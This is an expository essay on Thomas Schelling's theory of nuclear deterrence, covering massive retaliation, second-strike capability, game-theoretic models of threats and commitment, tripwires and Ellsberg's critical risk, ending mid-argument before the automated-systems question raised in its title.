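# Schelling's theory of deterrence: threats, commitment and risk in Arms and Influence, and whether automated systems can commit

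## The credibility of nuclear threats before Schelling, 1945 to 1960

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep an opponent from starting something. Criminal law and parents both rely on it, but since 1945 the word has mostly referred to preventing war between states with nuclear weapons. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) worked out much of its theory in two books, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wanted to know how a state can get others to believe a threat that it would regret carrying out. Later writers have asked whether automatic launch systems, computer programs and AI models can bind their owners, or themselves, in a way that an opponent believes.

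Schelling came to nuclear strategy from economics. According to his obituary in the Harvard Gazette (2016), he left Harvard after his doctoral course work to join the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, then moved to Truman's White House and wrote most of his dissertation at night. In 1958 he joined the Harvard faculty while also working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He recalled that he began studying surprise nuclear attack there as an intellectual puzzle, and realised only while working on it that the danger was real. He advised President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis and proposed the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In 2005 he shared the Nobel Prize in economics with the mathematician Robert Aumann.

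The two books overlap a good deal. *The Strategy of Conflict* collects essays, some of them mathematical, on bargaining in general, with examples from extortion, traffic and disciplining children as well as from the Cold War. *Arms and Influence* has far less mathematics and deals more closely with armies and diplomacy. In a 1980 preface, Schelling guessed that most readers by then used the first book for its theory rather than its foreign policy, and he referred those who wanted more on strategy to the second. He also introduced the word "compellence" in *Arms and Influence*, for a threat meant to make an opponent act.

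### Massive retaliation

Until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and for some years after that the Soviet Union had few means of delivering one to an American city. But the bomb had not kept North Korea from invading the South in 1950, and the war that followed was long and expensive. Dulles (1954), Eisenhower's Secretary of State, said in his New York speech *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* that American security cost more than $50 billion a year, with a projected deficit of $11 billion for 1954. He argued that if an enemy could pick the time, place and method of every fight, the United States would have to prepare for war in the Arctic and the tropics, by sea, land and air. He proposed to depend mainly on a capacity to retaliate at once, "by means and at places of our choosing". The policy became known as massive retaliation, after his phrase "massive retaliatory power".

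Dulles compared the arrangement to a town where householders lock their doors but post no armed guards, because they count on the community to punish burglars so reliably that few people try. The comparison holds only as long as the burglar cannot burn down the town in return. *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), reprinted by Teaching American History, made this objection within two months of the speech, arguing that atomic retaliation is a sure deterrent only for a country with a monopoly, or at least a vast superiority, in atomic weapons. It also objected to Dulles's plan to save money by cutting the forces that could resist a small attack on the spot, because a government without such forces has to choose between doing nothing and dropping an atomic bomb. Later events bore out this second objection.

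Dulles soon qualified the speech. According to TIME's *STRATEGY*, he told reporters that he had never said the United States would retaliate instantly, only that it must have the capacity to. Historians at the State Department's Office of the Historian consider the policy far more cautious in practice than its reputation suggests. But American caution did not remove the threat from Soviet bombs. The office's *Summary of Print Volume III* recounts that in November 1957 the Gaither Panel, a group of advisers to Eisenhower, expected the United States and the Soviet Union each to be able to annihilate the other within 12 to 20 years.

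Dulles told other officials that America's allies were coming to feel it would not start a general nuclear war over a limited Soviet attack, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. A note-taker, whose record of Dulles's views is in the Office of the Historian's collection, called the Europeans' doubt rational and wondered whether any President but Eisenhower would "take the awful risk" of so much damage to America to help Turkey. The note-taker added that Dulles had no answer. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records another discussion in which Dulles looked for an answer in tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, and suggested that the allies might have greater rights over their use. If Washington kept insisting that almost any war in Europe must be all-out nuclear war, he expected the allies to find this futile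 and drift into neutralism.

Dulles published a more hopeful version of this idea in *Foreign Affairs* in 1957. He argued that local forces strong enough to stop a conventional invasion would leave the aggressor to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war himself. Schelling compared this with the policy of 1954, under which the United States kept for itself the decision on whether, when and where to act, and preferred the later version in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence*. The two versions differ in who has to take the last step before disaster, and much of Schelling's theory grew out of that difference.

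The allies doubted the credibility of the American threat. Credibility is the degree to which the target of a threat believes that the threatener would carry it out, and it varies with what is at stake. Schelling observed that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France, or whether American missiles would strike Russia if France were attacked. He took the national border as a rough dividing line. A government hardly needs to say that it would fight for territory inside its border, but it has to persuade people that it would fight for territory outside.

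### Being able to strike back

Nobody will believe a threat to retaliate if the threatener lacks the means to carry it out, and in the late 1950s even the means were in question. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that many people were badly wrong to assume a few hydrogen bombs on each side would be enough to deter an attack. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability. The number of bombs and bombers a country has before the war is a poor measure of this capability, since the attacker may destroy most of them on the ground.

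Wohlstetter examined the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that a Russian attack would be folly even if Russia had ten thousand missiles and America had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. He assumed that the ten bombers stood at ten separate bases, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater. He calculated that under an attack on that scale, the chance of any one bomber surviving was about one in a million. He also disputed the popular belief that a third of America's bombers were in the air and ready at all times. In 1956 the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about four per cent of the time, and some of those hours were flown without bombs or a full load of fuel.

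In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), Albert Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It must operate for years in peacetime, within a budget and without accidents or false alarms that start a war. It must survive the attack. Someone must then be able to decide to retaliate and transmit the order. The bombers or missiles must have enough fuel to reach enemy territory, must get past the defences, and must destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. An attacker can study all six hurdles and exploit the one the force is least able to clear.

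Wohlstetter's problem of protecting retaliatory forces from a first strike was hard, but money and engineering could reduce it through protected missile silos and submarines. They could do much less about the Frenchmen's problem of whether a government would use those forces for an ally, and may have made it worse. Once both sides have forces that can survive a first strike, a government that launches a nuclear strike on behalf of an ally invites one on its own cities, so it may have strong reasons not to retaliate even when it can.

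### Enemies with something in common

Schelling started from the view that the two superpowers shared some interests even as they opposed each other. He held that international conflict is hardly ever like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and that interests would be purely opposed only in a war of complete extermination. Two motorists who meet at a crossing disagree about who should go first, but both want very much not to crash. A union and an employer disagree about wages, but both lose if a strike bankrupts the firm. Winning, in Schelling's sense, means doing well by one's own values, which need not mean doing better than the adversary.

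Deterrence needs both a conflict, which gives one side something to deter, and an outcome that both sides want to avoid, which gives it something to threaten. Schelling suggested that one might as well call his subject "the theory of precarious partnership". In the 1980 preface he described a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become a British defence minister. Strachey had known that enemies could have common interests, but until he read the book he had not seen that conflict and common interest could be parts of one structure.

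### Two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of the argument about nuclear threats can be explained with two very small games. Their payoffs are numbers that measure how good or bad each outcome is for each side. Both sides are assumed to know the payoffs and act on them. Schelling defended that kind of assumption as productive for theory, but left open whether the results would be a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature.

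Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers steer straight at each other. Both choose at the same moment whether to hold course or yield. The first number in each cell of the table is driver A's payoff.

| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A holds** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If B is going to hold, A does better to yield and lose 1 than to crash and lose 10. If B is going to yield, A does better to hold. So there are two stable outcomes, in each of which one driver holds and the other yields. Game theorists call these Nash equilibria because neither driver could gain by changing his choice alone. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which he holds, and would win if he could convince the other that he was certain to hold.

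In a third equilibrium, both drivers leave the choice to chance. Suppose B holds with probability *p*. Holding then brings A an average of −10*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 − 11*p*, and yielding brings −*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 1/10, so each driver holds one time in ten and they crash one time in a hundred. Slantchev's university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), work through the same game with a disaster of −5. Each side then holds one time in five, and disaster comes four times in a hundred. A worse disaster therefore makes a crash rarer but still possible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' essay accompanying the Nobel Prize, *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), uses a version in which two countries claim the same territory to show that improving what the loser gets reduces the risk of war. In the game above, if yielding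 to a driver who holds brought −5 instead of −1, each driver would hold one time in six and crashes would nearly triple.

The second game is closer to Dulles's problem because the players move in turn. The attacker first decides whether to attack a target such as an ally of the defender. If it attacks, the defender either concedes or retaliates with nuclear weapons. After retaliation, the attacker would still have enough nuclear weapons to strike back.

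| What happens | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, then concession | +1 | −1 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −10 | −10 |

Before the game starts, the defender announces that it will retaliate against any attack. The attacker can judge whether to believe this by reasoning backwards from the last move. Once an attack has happened, the defender gets −1 for conceding and −10 for retaliating, so it concedes. The attacker foresees this and attacks, because attacking yields +1 and leaving the ally alone yields 0. The announcement does not affect the outcome because it does not change any of the payoffs.

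"Retaliate if attacked" and "do not attack" form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side gains by departing from it alone. If the attacker believed the threat, its best reply would be not to attack, and the defender would never have to retaliate. As Slantchev notes, a threat leaves its maker worse off only when it fails. But the equilibrium rests on a plan that the defender would abandon if attacked. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Schelling's work on credible commitments inspired the economist Reinhard Selten to tighten the definition of equilibrium in 1965. Selten's subgame perfect equilibrium requires every part of a plan to be the best choice at the point where it would come into play, including points that the players expect never to reach, and the threat to retaliate does not meet this requirement.

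Bigger bombs do not make the threat more credible, because changing both −10s to −100 gives the defender even more reason to concede. Credibility depends on how retaliation compares with concession for the defender. When the Soviet Union could hardly reach America, the defender's payoff from retaliating might have been −0.5, better than the −1 from conceding, and the attacker could have expected retaliation. Soviet missiles changed only the payoff from retaliating. California differs from France in the payoff from conceding. If conceding means losing one's own country, it may well be worse than −10, and the threat to fight needs no further support. Wohlstetter had a different worry, that a surprise attack might remove the defender's option to retaliate altogether.

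A threat that most people doubt may still deter. An attacker who puts the chance of retaliation at *q* expects a payoff of 1 − 11*q* from attacking, which is negative once *q* passes 1/11, or about nine per cent. Reasoning backwards brings *q* down to zero only if the attacker is sure of the defender's payoffs and sure that the defender will act on them calmly in the middle of a war. No Soviet leader could be sure of that about an American President. The allies' doubts were reasonable, but the Soviet Union may have been deterred anyway. Still, a government that relies on such a threat depends on its enemy being unsure whether it would act sensibly. Schelling looked for a more reliable basis for deterrence in moves that a defender can make before any attack. The defender can give up the option of conceding, make conceding worse than retaliating, or threaten a risk of war instead of war itself.

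## How commitment makes a threat believable, 1956 to 1966

Schelling's "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), later reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains how a bargainer can gain by giving up options. Many of its examples come from ordinary haggling. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would take $16,000 rather than lose the sale. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. But if each knows the other's limit, neither can defend a price by arguing for it. The buyer may insist on $17,000, but the seller knows the buyer would pay $18,000 rather than lose the house, and the buyer knows the seller would come down too. One of them eventually gives way because he expects the other won't, and their limits alone don't determine which one.

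If the buyer merely announces that $16,000 is his last offer, the seller can ignore him. So the buyer in the essay makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the $20,000 the house is worth to him, so he would refuse. At $16,000 he still comes out $4,000 ahead. A seller who has seen the bet must take $16,000 or keep the house. A bet of $2,000 would be too small, because the buyer would still pay up to $18,000 and a seller who knew this could hold out for it.

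The seller can respond by offering the third person, who wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000, a small sum to cancel the bet. The buyer therefore does best to bet with someone the seller cannot easily reach, or with several people at once. Schelling admitted that the example was artificial but saw the same tactic in real negotiations. Union leaders who expect a wage offer of $1.60 may stir up their members to demand $2, so that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for less. A buyer may send an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and will not meet again for months.

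### Commitments, threats and promises

The house buyer's commitment is unconditional, since he will refuse a higher price whatever the seller does. A threat is a conditional commitment, such as to retaliate if someone attacks an ally. Schelling reserved the word "threat" for actions the threatener would rather not carry out when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is, in Schelling's terms, giving a warning, because most householders would want to call them anyway. A promise commits its maker to do something the other party wants, when he would otherwise have a reason to cheat. A company's legal "right" to be sued helps it borrow, because few people would lend money to a company they could not sue.

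In Chicken, an unconditional commitment is enough to win. Suppose that driver B pulls off his steering wheel in full view of A, as in *Strategic moves and commitment*, a chapter of an online guide to behavioural economics. B can now only hold, so A yields, losing 1 rather than the 10 he would lose in a crash. B gets +1, whereas in the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each loses 0.1 on average. If A had to choose first, B could instead threaten to hold if A held. This would also get him +1, because he wants to hold anyway when A yields.

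The defender of an ally does need a threat, which means being ready to retaliate after an attack and only then. In the game where an attacker moves first, an unconditional commitment to launch nuclear weapons would be useless, because the attacker would lose 10 whether it attacked or not. Since retaliating would leave the defender with −10, it must make conceding even worse for itself. Suppose it has staked so much on the ally's defence that conceding would bring −12. It would now retaliate after an attack. The attacker foresees this and does not attack, so both sides get 0. The defender has gained by making one of its own outcomes much worse, because that outcome does not occur.

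The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had written that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling disagreed. In this game, the defender could lose 20 by retaliating and the attacker only 10, and the threat would still work if the defender would lose more than 20 by conceding and the attacker knew it.

Promises can help in both games. If both drivers in Chicken could bind themselves to yield, each would get 0 instead of losing 0.1 on average. But each could gain 1 by holding while the other yielded, so a promise alone would not be enough. In the attack game, the payoff of 0 for not attacking assumes a promise that the defender will not launch its weapons unless attacked. An attacker who doubted that promise would have less reason to hold back. Every coercive threat implies a promise that the harm will not follow if the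 target complies, and Schelling called such promises assurances.

People often make a promise believable by putting a relationship at stake. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Roger Myerson (2009), describes an example in which two people meet twice. At the first meeting, each gets 3 if both are friendly and 2 if both are aggressive, but someone who is aggressive towards a friendly partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. If they never met again, each would do better by being aggressive, whatever the other did. At the second meeting, each gets 5 if both are friendly and 2 if both are aggressive, and in either case neither can gain by changing their behaviour alone. Suppose both plan to be friendly until someone is aggressive, and aggressive from then on. Cheating at the first meeting then gains 2 but loses 3 at the second, so both do better by keeping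 their word.

### Burning bridges and tripwires

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling looked for government actions that would work like pulling off the steering wheel. An army with a bridge behind it can retreat, and an enemy who expects it to retreat may keep advancing. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to consider how soldiers will fight when they have nowhere to go. The Greek commander Xenophon, facing an attack, placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine. When he had to attack a hill, he left its defenders a way to escape. Slantchev finds that the Trojans in the *Iliad* make the mistake of repeatedly trying to burn the Greeks' ships, even though they want the Greeks to leave.

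Schelling borrowed a term from accident law to describe this advantage. Before a collision there is often a period in which only one party can still prevent it. That party has the "last clear chance" and is held legally responsible. When both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to whoever can leave the last clear chance to the other. A protester who lies down in front of a bulldozer does this, if the driver can stop faster than the protester can get out of the way. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, is supposed to have applied the idea to Berlin. When he remarked that the city was not worth a war, someone reminded him that this was true for him too. He agreed, but pointed out that the West would have to cross a frontier to start one.

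West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and its garrison of about 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, could not have stopped the Soviet army. Schelling wrote of these troops, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would leave Washington with no graceful way to stop fighting. A small force in such a position is called a tripwire because an attack on it sets off a larger response. When the American government asked Congress to let it station divisions in Europe in peacetime, it argued openly that their purpose was to make American involvement automatic.

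A tripwire still leaves a President able to concede after the soldiers are killed. Their deaths would make conceding worse for him, like the −12 in the example above, and political scientists have since tried to find out how much worse. Slantchev adds that the troops have another benefit, because an attacker would have to come in strength to overcome them and could not then pass off the attack as a border incident.

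The garrison also marked out exactly what the Allies would defend. Their commitment to Berlin as a whole was vaguer, which allowed them to conclude, when the Wall went up in 1961, that they were not obliged to use force. Schelling suggested that the Wall might not have gone up if they had been clearly obliged to knock it down.

### Honour, law and delegation

A government can also stake its reputation. The Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek had retreated to Formosa, now usually called Taiwan, after losing the mainland to the Communists in 1949. In 1955 Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which authorised the President to use force to defend the island. Schelling thought that it was chiefly a message to the Chinese and the Russians. Congress was doing more than reporting an obligation that the country already had. By making the pledge in public, it increased what the United States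 would lose in prestige and leadership by backing down. (Later theorists called the part of this price that leaders pay at home audience costs.)

The United States was less sure of its commitment to Quemoy, a small Nationalist-held island just off the Chinese coast. Eisenhower and Dulles said that they might or might not respond to an attack on it, depending on whether they saw it as the start of an attack on Formosa. Chiang then moved a large part of his best troops there. They could hardly have withdrawn under fire, so he would have had to fight for the island, and the United States would probably have had to help him. Schelling considered this shrewd because it made retreat difficult for the Americans as well as for Chiang, and the Americans had no say in it. By 1958 Dulles maintained that the United States must not leave Quemoy under pressure, even though it had no vital interest there.

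Some governments have tried to bind their officers in advance. In a footnote, Schelling cited a Norwegian directive of 1949 that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order. They were to treat any order to stop as false and to keep resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb. A Swiss order of April 1940, which every soldier carried in his service book, declared that Switzerland would fight and that any statement to the contrary was enemy propaganda. Both seem to have been meant for discipline and morale, but an invader who knew of them would have had less hope of frightening a few ministers into surrender. Schelling also thought such rules could be quite dangerous.

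Another method is to hand the decision to someone with fewer doubts. Some people proposed giving German troops direct control of nuclear weapons, arguing that they would be less reluctant than Americans to use them and that Soviet leaders knew it. Some French commentators wanted to put France's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control. Slantchev notes that the opponent may not believe in the arrangement. A dictator, for example, may find it hard to imagine that Congress can bind a President. If Congress can, and the dictator takes the constraint for a bluff, the President will be unable to make the concession that would have settled the dispute.

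### Apparent irrationality

A threat can also be believable because the threatener seems reckless enough to carry it out. Schelling took an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who makes explosives for anarchists walks safely past the London police. He keeps a container of nitroglycerin in his jacket and a hand on the trigger, and the police believe he would blow himself up with them. A threat has little effect on someone who cannot understand it, and the threatener may not bother to make it. Schelling recalled how Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister of the early 1950s, frustrated British and American diplomats. He wore pajamas and reportedly wept, and they could not tell whether he even understood their threats.

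In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, they would burn, and "our rockets will fly automatically". His colleagues repeated the word "automatically". The French general Pierre Gallois admired this as shrewd deterrence. Schelling granted that it might intimidate someone, but he thought a country spending $50 billion a year on defence ought to have something better than a guess about its president's temper. He also argued that a government that has to appear responsible the rest of the time cannot keep up a reputation for recklessness on its most important decisions.

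On 22 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself and make "a full retaliatory response". Less than six months earlier, his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had explained a policy of controlled responses in proportion to the provocation. Schelling thought that full retaliation for a single missile would have been irrational, and probably contrary to Kennedy's own policy. Yet he did not dismiss the threat, because Kennedy could hardly have told his generals to ignore that part of the speech. Making the threat must therefore have made it somewhat more likely that one explosion would lead to all-out war.

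Some of the effect therefore came from changing what American officials might do in the confusion of a crisis, whatever the Soviets thought of the President's character. The American government would have found it hard to remove that possibility, even by promising restraint. Schelling observed that a responsible government finds it as difficult to guarantee that it will stay moderate as to look irrational when that would be useful. President Nixon later tried to look irrational, without success. According to Slantchev, he told his adviser Henry Kissinger that it would help if the Russians and the North Vietnamese thought him out of control and capable of using nuclear weapons.

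### Why commitments depend on each other

Quemoy mattered little to the United States in itself, and West Berlin was only a small part of one city. Schelling argued that the United States was committed to such places mainly because the Soviets would judge from its conduct there what it would do elsewhere. If it let them take California, for example, it could not persuade them that it would fight for Oregon or Florida. Giving up California would practically tell them that they could have Texas too, so they could complain of a broken promise if the United States attacked them in full force when they tried to take Texas. To protect a foreign country, a government has to get its enemy to see that country as something like California.

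Schelling gave an ancient precedent for the argument in another footnote. After Rome failed to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal, Roman envoys tried to recruit the Volciani, another Spanish people. An elder advised them to look for allies where no one had heard what happened to Saguntum.

If commitments are linked in this way, a treaty is neither necessary nor sufficient for commitment. The United States had no formal commitment to India when Chinese forces attacked it in 1962, but Schelling thought the United States would have been nearly as bound to prevent India's conquest as if the two countries had signed a treaty. He also doubted that any number of treaties could tie the United States to Pakistan as closely as to Britain. A government also cannot pass a resolution for every small place it wants the enemy to leave alone, because each additional pledge weakens the others.

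The enemy's expectations matter too, and no government fully controls them. Schelling complained that Western governments had strengthened the Soviet commitment to China by speaking for a decade of a single Sino-Soviet bloc. If everyone assumed that Moscow would treat an attack on China as an attack on Siberia, Moscow would lose face by treating it as anything less. He wanted the West to stop giving the Soviets the kind of commitment that Western governments found so difficult to create for themselves.

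Interdependence makes a threat to fight for an unimportant place more believable, but it also means that a dispute over such a place can start a war. Schelling wrote that almost everyone in Washington would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk Quemoy, because losing the island that way would not have counted as a retreat. The argument assumes that the Soviets drew conclusions about Berlin from what happened at Quemoy, and later scholars have disputed whether leaders judge each other that way.

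### Salami tactics and the way out

An opponent who cannot break a commitment may be able to wear it down with salami tactics, taking something in slices that are each too thin to be worth a fight. Schelling supposed that a child must have invented them. In his example, a boy whose parents forbid him to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. When nobody objects, he stands up, since no more of him is in the water than before. Then he wades about, going a little deeper each time, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Slantchev imagines the Soviets doing the same in Berlin, without an obvious invasion at any point for the other side to resist. They send military advisers to East Germany, then a few tank brigades for training, then a division to calm some border incidents, and then they close the road to the western half of the city.

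No commitment is precise enough to rule this out completely, since governments do not go to war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across a border. Schelling's main remedy was to divide the threat into small steps as well. A donor's threat to cut off all foreign aid if the recipient misuses some of it may be hard to believe, because the break would hurt both sides. A small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and the first cut helps persuade the recipient that the next will follow. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling added that it might help to be unreasonable now and then. Intruders may stay out of a country that sometimes reacts when it need not, as they might stay out of a field with a few hidden booby traps.

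The opponent can also use slow pressure. In 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied part of northern Italy against Allied policy, and announced that they would treat any attempt to move them as a hostile act. President Truman did not try to move them, but told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops withdrew, which they did. Schelling compared this to a landlord turning off the water instead of evicting a tenant.

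Governments sometimes want to escape their own commitments, but they generally cannot do so by announcement. Schelling pointed out that if they could, the commitments would have been worthless. Dulles could not just announce in 1958 that nobody cared about Quemoy, and the Chinese kept up enough military pressure to make any withdrawal look like a retreat. The Soviets had a similar problem over Cuba. In September 1962 they had declared that an attack on the island would be the beginning of war. After Kennedy announced a naval blockade in October, they accused the United States of piracy and treated the matter as a Caribbean dispute. They seem to have been trying to undo a commitment that they had never fully established.

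A bargainer who wants a concession may therefore have to help his opponent find an excuse for making it. "An Essay on Bargaining" suggests persuading the opponent that his original pledge was ambiguous, or that he can give way a little without breaking it. Schelling saw that the bargainer might also have to refrain from treating the concession as proof of weakness, since an opponent who will face him again needs some assurance that he won't.

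### Five conditions

These examples imply five conditions for a commitment to work. It must be hard to reverse. The target must see and believe it. The target must be able to tell what would trigger it. Complying must leave the target safe. And the target must not already have committed itself. Slantchev and *Strategic moves and commitment* both stress that commitments must be irreversible and observable, but in Chicken a failure of any of the five conditions can be harmful.

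If driver B has a spare steering wheel under his seat and A knows it, A will hold, and B will fit the spare, yield and lose 1. A fine for yielding will not help B unless it is more than 9, the difference between what he loses by crashing and by yielding. With a fine of 3, he would still yield and lose 4 instead of 1. The fine also changes the equilibrium in which both drivers leave the choice to chance. A holds four times in ten instead of once, while B still holds once in ten, so crashes become four times as common.

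If B pulls off his wheel without A noticing, A still holds one time in ten. B now holds every time, so they crash one time in ten instead of one in a hundred. B gains nothing from the extra danger, because he wins 1 nine times in ten and loses 10 the other time, the same average loss of 0.1 as before. But A does not need to be certain that the wheel is gone, because he does better to yield as soon as he puts the chance of B holding above one in ten.

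A vague trigger leaves B open to salami tactics. If B has sworn to crash when A "crowds" him, A can edge over the centre line ten times, and B loses a tenth of a point each time. A crash would lose him 10 points, so he never has good reason to crash over a tenth of a point, and he ends up losing 1 point, the same as if he had yielded at the start. If B has instead rigged his steering to lock when A passes some point that A cannot see, A may pass it without knowing and drive on into a crash.

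A will also refuse to yield if yielding does not make him safe. If he expects B to ram him anyway, he loses 10 either way and may as well hold. Repeated demands can have the same effect. If A believes that yielding today will bring ten more challenges, and that he will lose 1 each time, he would rather crash and lose 10 than yield and lose 11 in all.

Finally, if A has already pulled off his own steering wheel, B's commitment guarantees the crash. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter, each bound by whatever he signs. The buyer signs an offer of $16,000 while the seller's letter insisting on $19,000 is still in the post, and they lose a sale both wanted. Each has a reason to sign first, which makes this outcome more likely. Being out of reach can even help a bargainer, because the other party then knows that his own letter would arrive too late to stop anything.

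A commitment may meet all five conditions and still end in disaster, because the target may blunder or the trigger may go off by mistake. Slantchev notes that an alarm sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes respond to an innocent event, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. In the attack game, a defender loses 1 if everyone expects it to concede, and 10 if it is bound to retaliate and something goes wrong. It is therefore better off binding itself only if the chance of something going wrong is below one in ten. If it would lose 100 in a nuclear war, the chance must be below one in a hundred. Few governments could be confident that their commitments were that reliable, and Schelling went on to consider whether they could threaten something less than certain war.

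## Threats that create a shared risk, 1959 to 1966

The defender in the attack game threatens far more than it needs to. An attacker who stands to gain 1 and lose 10 will not attack once the chance of retaliation passes one in eleven, and a commitment to certain retaliation can do great harm if anything goes wrong. In 1959 and 1960, Schelling and another American economist, Daniel Ellsberg, worked out how a government might threaten a chance of disaster instead. They did much of this work independently, although both spent time at RAND.

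### Ellsberg's critical risk

In March 1959 Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave a series of public lectures in Boston on "the art of coercion". In the first, he used a bank robbery as an example, which the mathematician Bill Casselman retells in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*. In December 1958 a grey-haired woman in New York pushed a note through a bank teller's window. She had written that the glass on his ledge held acid, that she would throw it in his face unless he gave her what she wanted, and that she had two men with her and somebody would get shot. The teller gave her $3,420.

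The teller had to compare a certain loss with a possible one. Casselman puts the damage at 20 if he hands over the money, 100 if he refuses and she carries out her threat, and 0 if he refuses and she does nothing. Suppose she would carry out the threat with probability *p*. Refusing then costs the teller 100*p* on average and complying costs 20, so the two are equal when *p* = 1/5. Ellsberg called this probability the critical risk. Above it the victim does better to comply, and below it he does better to refuse. In general:

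critical risk = (cost of complying − cost of defying unpunished) ÷ (cost of being punished − cost of defying unpunished)

In the attack game, the attacker's payoff is 0 for complying, 1 for defying unpunished, and −10 for being punished, so the critical risk is 1/11, as before. A threatener doesn't have to convince anyone that she will probably act. For example, the teller should pay even if he thinks the odds are three to one that the woman is bluffing.

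*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the published text of the lecture, gave four ways to raise the victim's estimate of how likely the threat is to be carried out. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational (or, like Hitler, be irrational). But the estimate is the victim's subjective judgment, and Ellsberg concluded that logic could not supply the art of successful blackmail.

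Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, also applied the critical risk to the fear of surprise attack. Here it is the probability of an American strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. A high critical risk is good for both sides in this case, because the Soviets would need to be very sure an attack was coming before they launched their own.

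### Why a smaller threat can be better

If threats always worked, nobody would need to make them smaller. Schelling pointed out that someone whose promise succeeds has to keep it, so he has good reason not to promise too much. But someone who threatens to blow up both himself and his opponent, when threatening tear gas would have been enough, loses nothing by the excess if the opponent gives in.

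Threats sometimes fail, for instance because the threatener has misjudged what his opponent wants. Schelling combined all such reasons into a single probability, *P*, that a threat will fail however large it is. He then supposed that the threatener could commit himself to a lottery. In the attack game, the defender would retaliate with probability π after an attack and otherwise concede.

To deter an attacker who understands the lottery, π must be above 1/11. If the threat fails anyway, the defender loses 1 + 9π on average, so its expected loss from making the threat is *P*(1 + 9π). If it makes no threat and the attacker takes the ally, it loses 1. A threat of certain retaliation is therefore worth making only if *P* is below 10 per cent, as before, while a threat with π just above 1/11 is worth making if *P* is below 55 per cent. If *P* is 25 per cent, for example, the defender's expected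 loss is 2.5 with certain retaliation and about 0.45 with the smallest effective lottery.

This calculation assumes that a larger π would not deter anyone whom a smaller one had failed to deter. Schelling admitted that this was a special case. It applies if some burglars steal for money and the rest steal for fun, and no available penalty would stop those who steal for fun. If burglars vary more gradually, a higher chance of punishment deters more of them, and the threatener has to weigh that against the harm from a failed threat.

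A threat can also be carried out when the target has done nothing wrong, as when a watchdog bites a passerby. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who accelerates and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver can't make this threat without starting to carry it out, because the hitchhiker needs a moment to understand and obey. The threat depends on there being speeds that are dangerous but not certain to cause a crash. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no usable threat.

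### How large the risk has to be

The defender must still commit to the lottery in advance, because once attacked it would rather concede and lose 1 than hold the draw and lose an average of 1 + 9π. The hitchhiker's case suggests a way around this problem, because the danger in that case stops when the target gives in.

Suppose that after an attack the defender does something that creates a risk *r* of disaster before the attacker can withdraw. If they escape disaster and the attacker then withdraws, both sides are back at 0. The defender therefore expects to lose 10*r* by acting, which is less than the 1 it would lose by conceding if *r* is below 1/10. If the attacker stays, it faces the same risk again. Even if it could keep its prize after surviving that second risk, staying is not worth the danger once *r* exceeds its critical risk of 1/11. So it withdraws, and if it can foresee all this,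 it never attacks.

The defender now has a threat that it would want to carry out, even though the payoffs are unchanged and neither side has given up its ability to back down. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven't Got But One More Day'*, describe brinkmanship the same way, as creating a risk that is too high for the adversary but low enough for oneself. With the original payoffs, though, the risk has to lie between 9.1 and 10 per cent, and no government could control a risk that precisely. The table shows what happens when one of the stakes changes.

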